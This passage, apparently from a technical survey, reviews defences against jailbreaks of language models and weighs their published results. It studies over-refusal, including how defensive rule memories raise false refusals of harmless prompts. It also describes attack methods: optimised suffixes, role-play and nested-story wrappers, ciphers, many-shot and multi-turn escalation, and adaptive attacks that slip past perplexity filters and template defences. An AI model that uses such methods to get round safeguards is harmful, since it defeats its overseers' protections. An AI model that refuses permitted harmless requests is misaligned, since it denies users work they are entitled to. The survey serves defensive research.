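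The same experiments suggested that attackers would struggle to adapt, because the search algorithm could not both keep perplexity low and get an answer. At the strongest setting that left the attack effective, only 20% of the suffixes passed the windowed filter. Cutting the suffixes from 20 tokens to ten raised the attack success rate from 32% to 52% and let more of them pass the filter. However, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) later reported a successful attack on a strongly safety-trained model behind a perplexity filter, using a search that discards every candidate the filter would flag.

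Attacks in readable language raise perplexity little or not at all. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a perplexity filter on malicious instructions hidden in emails, a problem related to jailbreaks. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that generates unreadable text, but poorly against one whose text is readable. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), an automated attack called BEAST raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 inputs. Perplexity also varied so much between inputs that any threshold would have caused many errors. The paper concludes that a perplexity filter could be useful alongside other defences but is not practical alone.

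### Matching prompts to known templates

Perplexity does not help detect role-play jailbreaks, but attackers often reuse the same template with a new request, so a defender can look for the template. *RePD* (Wang, Liu and Xiao, 2024) used known templates to help a model separate the request from the template. It covered templates that surround the request, such as role play, and templates that encode it, such as Base64.

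Suppose a reader asks for a scene in which two librarians gossip about who committed the murder in the detective novel.

1. RePD searches a database of known jailbreak templates for the one most similar to the prompt. It finds a template for a scene between two gossiping booksellers.
2. It inserts a random harmful question into the template, and then writes out how to split the result back into template and question.
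3. The model receives this worked example along with the reader's prompt. Its instructions are to split the prompt in the same way, state the question, and only then respond.
4. The model writes "Who is the murderer?" and, with the bare question in front of it, probably refuses.

In the basic version, the primary model does the splitting itself. In a two-agent version, a separate defender agent does the splitting, and the primary model then answers the extracted question.

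The researchers tested RePD on six Llama-2 and Vicuna models. When the models were instructed to state the question but given no worked example, attacks succeeded 14% to 34% of the time, depending on the model. With the worked example, the rate was 5% to 12%. The paper's text reports considerably higher rates for the same comparison than its table does, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

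When the attack's template was missing from the database, the attack success rate stayed below 15%. The researchers explain that making the model state the question is already a defence, which a matching template strengthens. RePD is therefore only partly specialised to particular jailbreak families.

The two-agent version did better than the basic one on every model. The attack success rate fell from 4–26% to 1–6%, and the false refusal rate fell or stayed the same. Dividing the work gave better results here than it did for AutoDefense with most models, possibly because the answering model receives the question without its wrapper. However, the false refusal test was easy because it used 200 one-sentence questions that GPT-4 had written to be harmless. The second agent also roughly doubled the time taken.

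An attacker who knows how RePD works can design a prompt to defeat its instructions. Such attacks succeeded 42% to 76% of the time when the wording of the instructions was fixed. Randomly replacing words in the instructions with similar ones for each query reduced the success rate to between 2% and 11%.

RePD assumes that the prompt contains a complete harmful question, so it may find nothing to extract from a message in an attack that escalates gradually. The researchers limit their claims to template-based attacks.

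### MoJE: one classifier for each dataset

General guards become less effective when a harmful request is wrapped in a jailbreak. *DecipherGuard* (2025) found this by applying ten types of jailbreak to 1,879 unsafe prompts and testing three general guards and a perplexity filter on the resulting prompts. One remedy is to train classifiers on the jailbreaks themselves. In *MoJE* (Mixture of Jailbreak Experts), Cornacchia, Zizzo and colleagues (2024) trained a separate classifier, or "expert", on each of four datasets.

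The experts work with word counts. MoJE splits a prompt into words and punctuation marks and counts how often each of 30,298 known items appears. It includes punctuation because some attacks, including GCG, use unusual strings of it. The counts don't record word order, so "the butler killed the duke" and "the duke killed the butler" give every expert the same input. Counting pairs of neighbouring words would preserve some of the order, but detection fell from 90% to 80% when MoJE was tested this way.

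Each expert learned to distinguish one attack dataset from the same collection of about 59,000 benign prompts. The attack datasets were:

- Harmful Behaviors, with 512 plain harmful requests.
- Gandalf, with 1,000 attempts to make a model reveal a secret password in an online game.
- GCG-Vicuna, with 512 harmful requests followed by optimised suffixes.
- Jailbreak Prompts, with 666 prompts that users had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites.

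For each dataset, Cornacchia and colleagues tried both logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They kept whichever of these simple classifiers scored better on a measure that penalises false alarms more heavily than missed attacks.

Only GCG-Vicuna corresponds to a single jailbreak family. The prompts in Harmful Behaviors have no wrapper, and Jailbreak Prompts mixes the methods users were sharing at the time. An expert may learn a dataset's topic instead of the jailbreak method. The Gandalf expert could do well by looking for the word "password". GCG-Vicuna was built from the requests in Harmful Behaviors, so its expert could succeed by recognising the requests and ignoring the suffixes.

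Each expert outputs a probability that the prompt is a jailbreak. MoJE combines the probabilities p₁ to p₄ as follows:

score = max(p₁, …, p₄) if the maximum is at least 0.5, and the average of p₁, …, p₄ otherwise.

If the experts output 0.1, 0.05, 0.8 and 0.2, the score is 0.8 and MoJE blocks the prompt. If they output 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the score is 0.25 and the prompt passes. When every probability is below 0.5, their average is too, so MoJE blocks a prompt if and only if at least one expert would. The average affects only how MoJE ranks the prompts that pass.

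The table compares MoJE with single classifiers and two other guards on the held-out test data. ProtectAI is a small language model trained to detect prompt injections. The counts follow from the recall, precision and accuracy that Cornacchia and colleagues report.

| Defence | Jailbreaks caught, out of 533 | Share caught | Benign prompts flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoJE | 482 | 90.4% | 17 | 0.15% |
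| One XGBoost classifier | 469 | 88.0% | 14 | 0.12% |
| One logistic regression | 479 | 89.9% | 46 | 0.40% |
| ProtectAI | 304 | 57.0% | 139 | 1.20% |
| Llama Guard | 192 | 36.0% | 10 | 0.09% |

MoJE caught far more jailbreaks than Llama Guard, but so did a single XGBoost classifier trained on all four datasets. MoJE caught 13 more jailbreaks than that classifier and flagged three more benign prompts. Most of MoJE's advantage over Llama Guard seems to come from training on these datasets, and little from having separate experts.

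The comparison also favours MoJE because the test prompts came from the same datasets as its training prompts. Cornacchia and colleagues do not know what data the other guards' developers used. Llama Guard is also at a disadvantage because it is designed to detect harmful content, and asking for the password in a game is not obviously harmful. Two commercial services, OpenAI's moderation tool and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, caught 5.4% and 44.0% of the jailbreaks. Their reported accuracy implies that they were tested on far fewer benign prompts, so their false alarms are not comparable with MoJE's.

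Cornacchia and colleagues claim that MoJE is faster than the other guards and can run on a single processor core. They give no timings, but the claim is plausible for a program that counts words, especially compared with Llama Guard, which has seven billion parameters. A clearer advantage of separate experts is that developers can add one for a new attack without retraining the others.

### MOMAT: letting training divide the work

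MoJE sets each expert's speciality through the choice of its dataset, whereas *MOMAT* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lets training determine it. *MOMAT* protects quantised models, which are compressed to run on small devices. Compression can weaken a model's safety training.

MOMAT converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the most similar examples in several collections, called atlases. An atlas can cover a harmful topic, such as violence or self-harm, or contain harmless examples. The embedding and the similarity scores form the input, z, to a set of small neural networks called experts. There are typically three to five experts, and all receive the same input.

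A learned gate decides how much each expert's score counts. For a prompt with embedding e, the weight of expert j is

αⱼ = exp(wⱼ · e + bⱼ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · e + bₖ),

where training sets the numbers w and b for each expert. The weights are all positive and add up to 1. If sⱼ is the score that expert j calculates from z, the probability that the prompt is harmful is

p = σ(α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₖsₖ),

where k is the number of experts and σ is the function 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. MOMAT blocks the prompt if p reaches a threshold.

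Suppose three experts give scores of 3, −1 and −2, so only the first classifies the prompt as harmful. If the gate assigns weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the total is 1.7 and p is 0.85. If it assigns 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the total is −1.3 and p is 0.21. With a threshold of 0.5, MOMAT would block the prompt with the first set of weights and pass it with the second. MoJE would block it in both cases, because it blocks a prompt if any expert flags it.

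During training, the gate could learn to rely on only one expert. Li and colleagues discourage this with a penalty that grows as the experts' average weights become less equal. The penalty keeps all the experts in use but does not ensure that each learns a recognisable speciality.

With two quantised models, MOMAT reduced the attack success rate to zero on both test sets and did not increase false refusals.

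| Model | Test set | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, MOMAT | False refusals, with or without MOMAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | AdvBench | 32.5% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | Malicious Instruct | 28.0% | 0% | 14.0% |
| Mistral-7B | AdvBench | 68.2% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Malicious Instruct | 67.5% | 0% | 17.0% |

The harmless requests in this test covered the same topics as the harmful ones, which makes the unchanged false refusal rate more impressive. However, AdvBench and Malicious Instruct consist of harmful instructions without jailbreak wrappers. The results therefore show that MOMAT detects harmful topics, which a general guard also does, but provide little evidence about jailbreak families. Three other defences also reduced the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B to zero, so the test was too easy to distinguish between the best methods.

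Li and colleagues do not report what each expert learned or how well a single expert would have done. The experts may have specialised by topic, by writing style or in some way that is hard to describe. This makes MOMAT harder to maintain than MoJE, because a developer cannot easily tell which expert should have caught a new kind of jailbreak.

### A defender for many-shot jailbreaks

Many-shot jailbreaks are easy to recognise because they contain a long series of invented exchanges. A specialist defender could count these exchanges, or remove them and judge the final request alone.

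GrootAI, the defender tested against many-shot jailbreaks in *Guardians of the Agentic System* (Barua, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), is closer to a general guard than a specialised one. In the simulation, an attacking agent sends a series of prompts to a second agent that is prone to give dangerous answers, while GrootAI monitors the conversation. It has tools for detecting harmful content, blocking a reply, writing a safe replacement and alerting an administrator. None of these tools is specific to many-shot jailbreaks.

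The 94% detection accuracy that the abstract reports for Gemini 1.5 Pro comes from a separate experiment, not a test of defence against jailbreaks. In that experiment, an agent looked for compromised AI systems on a simulated network, and the researchers had scripted those systems' responses. The results section, however, describes the same figures as a measure of how human-like the models' text was.

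The paper reports jailbreak success rates from 68.5% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 80.1% with a small DeepSeek model. It gives no matching figures with and without GrootAI, so the experiment cannot show whether the defender helped. Longer prompts succeeded more often with every model, which fits the idea that many-shot attacks get stronger with more examples. But the researchers measured length in characters, and a prompt can be long for other reasons. They also acknowledge that their simulated situations would not really occur in practice.

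### Combining the verdicts

A system with a defender for each family needs a rule for combining their results. The simplest rule, which MoJE uses, is to block an input if any defender flags it. A jailbreak usually shows features of only one or two families, so most of the defenders are unlikely to flag it. But each new defender can also block acceptable inputs.

Suppose there are ten defenders, each wrongly flags 1% of benign inputs, and their errors are independent. A benign input gets through only if all ten allow it, so the share blocked is

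1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰ = 9.6%.

If each defender wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, and their errors are independent, 20 defenders together will wrongly flag 18.2% and 50 will wrongly flag 39.5%. To keep the total at 1% with ten defenders, each could wrongly flag only about 0.1%. A developer can set each defender to flag fewer prompts, but it will then miss more jailbreaks.

Real defenders are unlikely to err independently. The total false-positive rate would be 1% if all ten flagged the same benign inputs and 10% if no two flagged the same one. Family specialists look for different traces, so their errors may overlap little, which would put the total near 10%.

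Cornacchia and colleagues added three experts to MoJE's original four, one for each new dataset. The share of acceptable prompts flagged in XSTest, a set of deliberately difficult cases, rose from 0% to 8.6%, which is consistent with three blocked prompts out of only 35. On BoolQ, a set of ordinary yes-or-no questions, the share rose only from 0% to 0.04%. The share of acceptable prompts that extra defenders wrongly flag thus depends heavily on how much those prompts resemble attacks.

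Requiring two defenders to agree would prevent most false alarms, but it would also miss most jailbreaks when each defender specialises in one family. Suppose that each of ten defenders, acting independently, catches 90% of jailbreaks from its own family and 1% of those from other families. If any defender can block, the system catches 90.9% of jailbreaks. If two must agree, it catches only 7.8%, because defenders rarely flag jailbreaks from outside their own family. Averaging the scores has the same weakness. If one defender gives a probability of 0.95 and nine give 0.05, the average is 0.14.

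A router can avoid the problem by sending each input to one defender, so the other nine cannot wrongly flag it. If each defender wrongly flags 1% of the benign inputs it receives, the system blocks 1% of benign inputs instead of 9.6%. It also runs only the router and one defender per input. In MOMAT, by contrast, every expert scores every prompt, and the gate only weights the results.

The disadvantage is that a jailbreak sent to the wrong defender will probably get through. Suppose the router chooses correctly for 90% of jailbreaks. The right specialist catches 90% of these, and the wrong ones catch 1% of the remainder, so the system catches

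0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 81.1%.

Sending each input to the two most likely defenders is a compromise. The last row of the table assumes that these two include the right defender for 97% of jailbreaks. All the figures are invented for illustration and assume independent errors.

| Rule | Benign inputs blocked | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Any of ten defenders can block | 9.6% | 90.9% |
| Two of ten must agree | 0.4% | 7.8% |
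| One defender, router always right | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| One defender, router right for 90% of jailbreaks | 1.0% | 81.1% |
| Two defenders, either can block | 2.0% | 87.5% |

The router's benefit is probably smaller in practice, because it sends each defender the benign inputs that most resemble its family. For example, a defender against gossip scenes might wrongly flag 1% of all benign inputs. If one benign input in ten is a story request, and all of the false alarms are among these requests, the defender flags 10% of them, and they are the benign inputs that the router sends it. If the other nine defenders do the same, each with its own tenth of the inputs, the system blocks 10% of benign inputs even with a perfect router. A router prevents a false alarm only when it keeps the input away from the defender that would have flagged it. To learn how much a router helps, a developer has to measure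 each defender's false refusal rate on the inputs it would receive.

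## How do defenders learn from attacks that succeed?

A perplexity filter or a classifier trained on one jailbreak family does not change after it is installed, so a new jailbreak that gets past it once will get past it again. Some other defenders do change after a failure, by updating a model's instructions, a classifier's weights, or a list of rules stored outside any model, depending on the design.

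### An attacking and a defending agent

In *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) had one agent write jailbreaks and another write the defence, so that each could learn from the other's successes. The defence is a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before every user message, and the method needs no retraining. Each round has four steps.

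1. The protected model answers a set of jailbreak prompts, which in the first round are 80 prompts written by people. Another model sorts the attempts into successes and failures.
2. The attacking agent compares each failed prompt with a similar one that succeeded, notes why the second one worked, and rewrites the failed prompt. It has up to three tries.
3. For each successful jailbreak, the defending agent writes a milder version that the model would refuse. It compares the two, writes advice on resisting the jailbreak, and checks whether the model refuses once the advice comes first.
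4. The defending agent condenses the advice that worked into the system prompt for the next round. It also writes advice about harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused.

The researchers ran ten rounds and then tested the system prompt against ten attacks. The table gives the average attack success rates and the false refusal rates on 200 harmless prompts from XSTest, all as percentages. The "no attacking agent" columns are for a system prompt that the defending agent wrote from the 80 original jailbreaks alone.

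| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, no attacking agent | Attack success, ten rounds | False refusals, no defence | False refusals, no attacking agent | False refusals, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40.68 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 32.5 | 65.5 | 55.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.55 | 57.32 | 58.45 | 36.5 | 55.5 | 51.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 64.48 | 55.67 | 50.64 | 37.0 | 59.5 | 53.5 |

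With GPT-3.5, the attack success rate fell by about 40 points before the attacking agent wrote anything, and by less than half a point over the ten rounds that followed. Over those rounds, the rate fell by five points with Vicuna and rose by one with Mistral. Most of the protection therefore came from studying existing jailbreaks rather than from the contest between the agents. The rounds also reduced false refusals, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the advice about wrongly refused prompts, but the defended models still refused many more harmless prompts than the undefended ones.

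Zhou and colleagues suggest that the defence worked best with GPT-3.5 because that model understands safety instructions better. Their results from using one model's system prompt with another supported this. After five rounds, the prompt written for Mistral left an attack success rate of 6.75% with GPT-3.5 but 55.94% with Mistral itself. Since the prompt was the same, the difference lies in how well each model followed it.

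The system prompt does not change after the rounds end, so this defender cannot learn from jailbreaks that first appear after deployment unless someone runs the procedure again.

### Retraining a guard on variants of one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, propose learning from successful jailbreaks after deployment. They assume that a developer cannot check replies before sending them, perhaps because checking is too slow, but can find the successful jailbreaks later. The developer then has a few examples of a new jailbreak and wants to block others of the same kind.

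Suppose the publisher finds that one reader got the murderer's name through a gossip scene. A language model summarises the method and writes variants of the prompt that ask for other restricted information. The publisher fine-tunes a guard by continuing its training on these variants and an equal number of ordinary prompts. The publisher then adjusts the guard's threshold so that the system refuses about as many prompts as before.

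The researchers tested this with six attack methods and three primary models, using Llama Guard 2 to screen prompts. For each method, a language model made 1,000 attempts to write variants. The test covered new requests in the same wrappers and altered wrappers that the guard had not been trained on. For example, one attack used a Caesar cipher and numerical character codes during training but Morse code during the test. Another hid requests in unfinished tables and programs during training but in an unfinished paragraph during the test.

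With one example of each method, the fine-tuned guard reduced the attack success rate more than 240-fold (99.6%) on the familiar wrappers and more than 15-fold (93.6%) on the altered ones. In one alternative, a language model wrote text patterns that matched the observed jailbreaks. This reduced the success rate more than 15-fold on familiar wrappers but lost much more of its effect on the altered ones. A text pattern depends on particular wording, which an attacker can change easily.

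When the researchers fine-tuned the guard on copies of the single example, the average attack success rate over both kinds of wrapper was 12%. With 1,000 attempts at generated variants per method, the rate was about 1.3%. Some attempts failed to preserve the harmful request. For example, a request for a bomb made from household items became a request for a device to warn the neighbourhood in an emergency. If such a prompt enters the training data, the guard learns to block a harmless request.

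False refusals rose only slightly on WildChat, a collection of real user prompts, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that training on prompts from the same collection probably helped. In the test on altered wrappers, the guard had already trained on an example of every attack method. The results therefore show that one example can protect against changes to a known method, but not whether the guard can stop an entirely new one.

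Peng and colleagues point out that the developer has to find a jailbreak before malicious users have done much with it, and then update the guard quickly. The approach is therefore less suited to risks where a single reply could cause serious harm, because the update would come too late.

### A memory of rules

Fine-tuning takes time and a guard whose weights the developer can change. Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, replaced it with a list of written rules that grows after each failure the system detects. A rule has the form

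label L: if the request uses P, then D,

where L names the wrapper, P describes its structure and D states what the model must refuse. The rule leaves out the harmful topic, so it can apply to any request in the same wrapper. This is family specialisation, with a sentence of text in place of a trained classifier.

For each message, the system does the following:

1. A classifier labels the wrapper. It chooses a label already in the memory, "other" if the wrapper matches none of them, or "benign" if there is no wrapper.
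2. The system retrieves at most two rules. It looks first for rules with the same label. If there are none, a model selects the rules about the most similar methods, and a keyword search is the last resort. A message labelled benign skips this step.
3. A decision agent considers the message and the rules, and then chooses to allow the request, refuse it softly or refuse it strictly. If there are no rules, the system allows the request.
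4. The primary model answers under that decision. A strict refusal has to open with a fixed apology and stay under 80 words.
5. A judge rates the harmfulness of the answer from 1 to 10.
6. If the rating is 7 or more and the label is not benign, a reflection agent writes a new rule. The system discards duplicates and keeps at most four rules per label.

One model performs all these steps with different prompts, and its weights do not change. Hu and Hooi present the memory as their contribution and the division into agents as a way to implement it.

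Suppose the publisher's system starts with an empty memory. A reader asks for a story whose characters write stories of their own, five levels deep, with the characters at the deepest level discussing who committed the murder. The classifier detects a wrapper but has no labels to choose from, so it returns "other". The system has no rules to retrieve, and the model names the murderer. The judge rates the reply 9. The reflection agent then writes a rule, labelled "nested role play", to refuse requests that use stories within stories to obtain restricted details. Later, another reader uses the same nesting to ask who stole the necklace in a different novel. The classifier chooses the new label, the system retrieves the rule, and the decision agent selects a strict refusal.

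The case in the paper follows the same course. The first request was for a way to attack software, and the later one was about giving children access to firearms. The two prompts are identical except for the words that name the task, so the case shows that a rule can carry over to a new topic, but not whether it would carry over to a wrapper with new wording.

### What the rule memory achieved

Hu and Hooi combined the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench with four attack families. DeepInception nests stories inside stories, CodeChameleon encrypts the request and presents it as a programming task, ReNeLLM rewords it and hides it in a task such as completing a table, and FlipAttack reverses the text. The primary models were two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and Google's Gemini-3-Flash-Preview. All three refused every request presented without one of these attacks.

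The memory started empty for each family's stream of prompts, so the system handled each prompt using only the rules it had learned from earlier ones. Attacks that succeeded before it had learned anything still counted as successes. GPT-4o-mini graded the final results using the same scale and threshold as the internal judge, but it is a different model, so the system could not simply learn to satisfy its own grader.

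The table gives the judged attack success rates, in percent, with Qwen2.5-7B. In-context defence is a simpler method that places examples of refusals in the prompt.

| Attack family | No defence | AutoDefense | In-context defence | AegisLLM | Rule memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 14.6 | 8.3 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| CodeChameleon | 57.0 | 18.3 | 23 | 4 | 1.4 |
| ReNeLLM | 27.0 | 10.2 | 43 | 2 | 1.1 |
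| FlipAttack | 30.4 | 18.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

On all three models, the rule memory did much better than AutoDefense, whose agents judge each reply from scratch. With Llama3.1-8B, attack success rates were 9.5% to 18.2% for AutoDefense and at most 3.1% for the rule memory. With Gemini, they were 3.3% to 8.5% for AutoDefense and at most 0.8% for the rule memory.

AegisLLM is a more demanding comparison, although it too keeps no record of past attacks. Averaged over the four attack families, 2.0% of attacks succeeded against AegisLLM and 1.6% against the rule memory. AegisLLM did better against DeepInception and slightly worse against the other three. Hu and Hooi call it a strong peer, but argue that it lacks the robustness across interactions that a persistent memory provides. Their argument is a reason to expect memory to help, but a difference of 0.4 percentage points is too small to show that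 it does, especially as the paper rounds AegisLLM's results to whole numbers.

The gap looks much larger when a keyword search for refusals replaces the model judge. By that measure, FlipAttack succeeds 61% of the time against AegisLLM and 1.0% of the time against the rule memory. But a keyword search favours stock refusals such as the rule memory's fixed apology, and Hu and Hooi treat the model judge's figures as their main results.

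The lowest figures, 0.1% for three of the four families with Gemini, are hard to reconcile with the procedure, because one harmful reply in 520 is already 0.19%. Averaging over several runs could produce 0.1%, but the paper mentions no repeated runs.

In an ablation on CodeChameleon with the two open models, Hu and Hooi removed one component at a time, and each removal raised the attack success rate substantially:

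- Without reflection, the memory stayed as it was and the same kind of attack kept succeeding.
- Without the decision agent, the rules were only reminders, and the model often complied with the jailbreak anyway.
- Without selective retrieval, the model received every rule at once and often failed to refuse. Hu and Hooi suggest that it had no clear signal about which rules applied.

The second result agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding, from Mistral and Vicuna, that good written advice was not enough when a model did not follow it reliably. An explicit order to refuse seems to matter as much as the content of the rule. The ablation does not test a fixed list of hand-written rules, one for each family, which would show how much of the benefit comes from learning and how much from having a suitable rule.

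Retrieving up to one rule worked about as well as retrieving up to two, and storing up to two rules per label worked about as well as storing up to four. But a single rule may be enough when every attack comes from one family, so mixed traffic could give a different result.

The defence makes 3.07 times as many model calls as the undefended model and takes 1.43 times as long. The three regular calls produce the label, the decision and the answer. Time rises less than the number of calls, probably because the classifier and the decision agent each write a single line. The reported count probably leaves out the judge, which rates every answer in the printed algorithm and would usually add a fourth call. Users would not have to wait for that call, because the system sends the answer whatever the rating.

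On ordinary tests of knowledge and mathematics, accuracy changed little. The largest loss was 2.3 points, for Gemini on mathematics problems.

### Learning starts with a harmful reply

The judge's rating does not stop the answer, so the first person to use a new wrapper still receives the harmful content. With Qwen2.5-7B and CodeChameleon, an attack success rate of 1.4% means about seven harmful replies in 520. When Hu and Hooi plotted the Gemini results in batches of 20, nearly all the successes fell in the first batch.

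If the failures come at the start, the attack success rate depends on the stream's length. Seven failures are 1.4% of 520 attacks but 14% of 50. If the 520 attacks instead came from 26 families of 20 attacks each, and the system failed seven times before learning each family, it would let through 182 attacks, or 35%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since a rule about one wrapper may help with a similar one. Attackers also copy each other's prompts, so a real service may well receive long runs of the same wrapper. Still, each published stream contains only one family, which is the most favourable case for such a system.

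An attack that combines several wrappers would be a harder test, because the classifier gives each message only one label. Hu and Hooi claim in the abstract, introduction and conclusion that their method remains robust under an adaptive attack of this type. The August 2026 version of the paper contains no results for the attack and no description of how they constructed it.

A harmful reply also teaches the system nothing unless the classifier has detected a wrapper and the judge has noticed the harm. Let w and d be the probabilities of these two events. If they are independent and stay the same for every attack, the expected number of harmful replies up to the first one that produces a rule is

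1 / (w × d).

This is 1.2 replies when w and d are both 0.9, and ten when w is 0.5 and d is 0.2. If the classifier always labels a wrapper as benign, the system never learns to stop it. Assuming independence is optimistic, because the classifier and the judge run on the same model that answered the jailbreak. A 7-billion-parameter model that fails to detect harm in an answer while writing it may also fail to detect it when judging the answer.

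The judge could also block the replies it rates as harmful. This would stop every attack that now leads to a rule, including the first. The rule memory would still have two advantages over such a reply guard. A rule written after one detected failure can stop later attacks whose replies the judge would have missed, and the system can start sending an answer before the judge has read it. Hu and Hooi did not test the judge as a reply guard, so their results do not show how much these advantages matter.

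*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that withholds the reply while checking it. When a classifier flags a request as unsafe, a guard model rewrites it as a summary with a list of its risky elements and instructions on what to refuse. The primary model answers this prompt, and a separate model scores the answer. If the score is too low, the guard revises its prompt based on the failure and the primary model tries again. The user receives an answer only when it passes or, presumably, when the system reaches its limit on attempts.

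During training, the system stores all these attempts. It pairs prompts that led to safe answers with prompts that did not, and fine-tunes the guard to prefer the former. Li and colleagues trained the guard on attacks from two methods, GCG and AutoDAN-Turbo, against one model, Qwen-7B. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate then fell from 29.4% to 8.4% on Gemini-3-Flash and from 43.4% to 6.2% on Llama-3-8B, neither of which was used in training. On Qwen-7B, the success rates of five attack methods, including three not used in training, fell from 39.7–59.1% to at most 8.1%.

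These figures come from a single round of defence, without retries, so they measure what the guard learned in training. In the tests, the guard's weights were fixed and it had no access to the stored attempts. EvoDefense can correct itself while handling a request, but it carries nothing over to the next one until someone retrains it. The attacks were also written against the undefended models, which makes them easier to withstand than attacks adapted to the guard.

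### False refusals as the memory fills

Each new rule adds another ground for refusal. Hu and Hooi measured how often Qwen2.5-7B refused the safe prompts in XSTest. The false refusal rate was 3.6% with an empty memory, the same as for the undefended model, and 9.6% after the system had learned from all four attack families. On the 250 safe prompts in the full set, that is a rise from 9 refusals to 24.

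Hu and Hooi nevertheless claim in the abstract that over-refusal does not increase as the memory grows. They attribute the refusals to the imprecision of the classifier, which mislabels prompts such as "kill a process" as attacks, and not to accumulated rules. However, these mistakes caused no refusals until the memory contained rules that a mislabelled prompt could trigger. The classifier and the growing memory therefore cause the refusals together, and the refusal rate for harmless questions nearly tripled.

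Four families are also a small number, and the paper gives no measurements between the empty memory and the full one, so it is unclear whether the false refusal rate would level off or keep rising with each new label. The judge can also raise the rate by mistakenly rating a harmless answer as harmful, which adds a rule against a harmless kind of request. An attacker might try to cause this error on purpose.

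XSTest does not cover the harmless requests that wrapper rules are most likely to affect. Its prompts are short questions without wrappers, whereas a rule about nested role play could lead the defender to refuse someone who wants a harmless story within a story. The decision agent can still allow such a request after retrieving the rule, but Hu and Hooi did not measure how often it does.

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MEMBRANE* that a list of blocking rules makes a guard more likely to refuse anything that resembles a stored attack. They therefore designed a memory in which each entry pairs a condition for blocking with a condition for permitting a similar but harmless request. An entry for the detective novel might block nested stories that ask for the murderer's name and permit nested stories about characters the reader has invented.

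The system writes each memory entry from a harmful prompt and a harmless one that uses the same method. It updates the memory when it lets the harmful prompt through or refuses the harmless one, so it learns from both successful attacks and false refusals. For a new message, it retrieves many similar entries, and a second check discards those that do not apply.

Choi and colleagues tested it on AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful tasks for models that use tools, with 176 harmless counterparts. Across six attacks, their system refused 7% to 14% of the harmless tasks. Other defences with adaptive memories refused 28% to 53%, and guards with fixed rules refused up to 85%. Hu and Hooi's system came later and was not included, but it has the one-sided kind of memory that the test was designed to expose.

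The main results come from a memory that the researchers filled in advance and then froze. They also ran 12 streams in which the memory started with no examples of the attack used in that stream and could keep changing. They scored each stream by the harmonic mean of the share of harmful prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts allowed, so a system cannot score well by refusing everything. Continued learning improved the score in 11 of the 12 streams, by up to 32.2 points.

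This is better evidence for learning during use than attack success rates alone, because it also counts false refusals. But each update starts from a harmful prompt and a harmless counterpart that are already labelled. Messages to a deployed service arrive without labels or counterparts, so the developer would have to generate the harmless versions and rely on people or a fallible judge to decide which requests were harmful, as Hu and Hooi's system already does.

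## How do defenders handle an attacker who keeps trying over many turns?

Hu and Hooi's rule memory carries lessons from one conversation to the next. A defender can also use what the user has already asked in the current conversation. Attackers exploit long conversations in two ways, which need different defences.

In repeated attempts, each message is a complete jailbreak, which the attacker revises after each refusal. For example, a reader who fails to get the murderer's name with a gossip scene tries the scene again in cipher. PAIR, an automated attack, uses a model to do this rewriting and succeeds in about twenty queries, according to *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026). Gradual escalation spreads the request over several messages, as in the reader's series of questions about alibis. Crescendo automates this approach.

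A defender that judges each message alone has to catch every attempt. If it misses 5% of attempts independently, the chance that at least one of twenty gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Refusals also help the attacker by showing which versions failed. If the attacker escalates gradually, even a perfect judge of single messages can fail, because no single message contains the request. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites tests in which people attacking over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that held single-message attacks to a success rate below 10%.

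### CoopGuard's four agents

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks*, designed a defence against repeated attempts and set gradual escalation aside. Their system, CoopGuard, has four agents:

- The deferring agent rates how likely it is that the user is attacking, and slows the attacker with delays or vague replies.
- The tempting agent writes decoys that look helpful but contain nothing harmful.
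- The forensic agent logs the conversation and reports on the attacker's methods.
- The system agent considers the other agents' output and chooses whether to monitor, delay, misdirect, refuse or escalate.

The agents share a record of each message, the action taken, the reply and the latest forensic report. The tempting agent also uses the earlier decoys when it writes a new one. If the reader asks for the gossip scene after two failures, the agent might write a lively scene in which the booksellers hint at four suspects but name nobody. All the agents run on GPT-5 with fixed weights, and the system agent adapts them by changing their role instructions between turns.

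The deferring agent's suspicion score counts earlier messages as well as the current one. If fₖ is its rating of message k, the score at turn t is

Sₜ = σ(fₜ + λfₜ₋₁ + λ²fₜ₋₂ + … + λᵗ⁻¹f₁),

where σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, as in MOMAT. The decay factor λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old messages stop counting. The ratings below are invented, with λ = 0.5.

| Turn | Message | Rating | Decayed sum | Score with history | Score for the message alone |
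|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the murderer's name | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | Rewords the question | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 3 | Asks for a gossip scene | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
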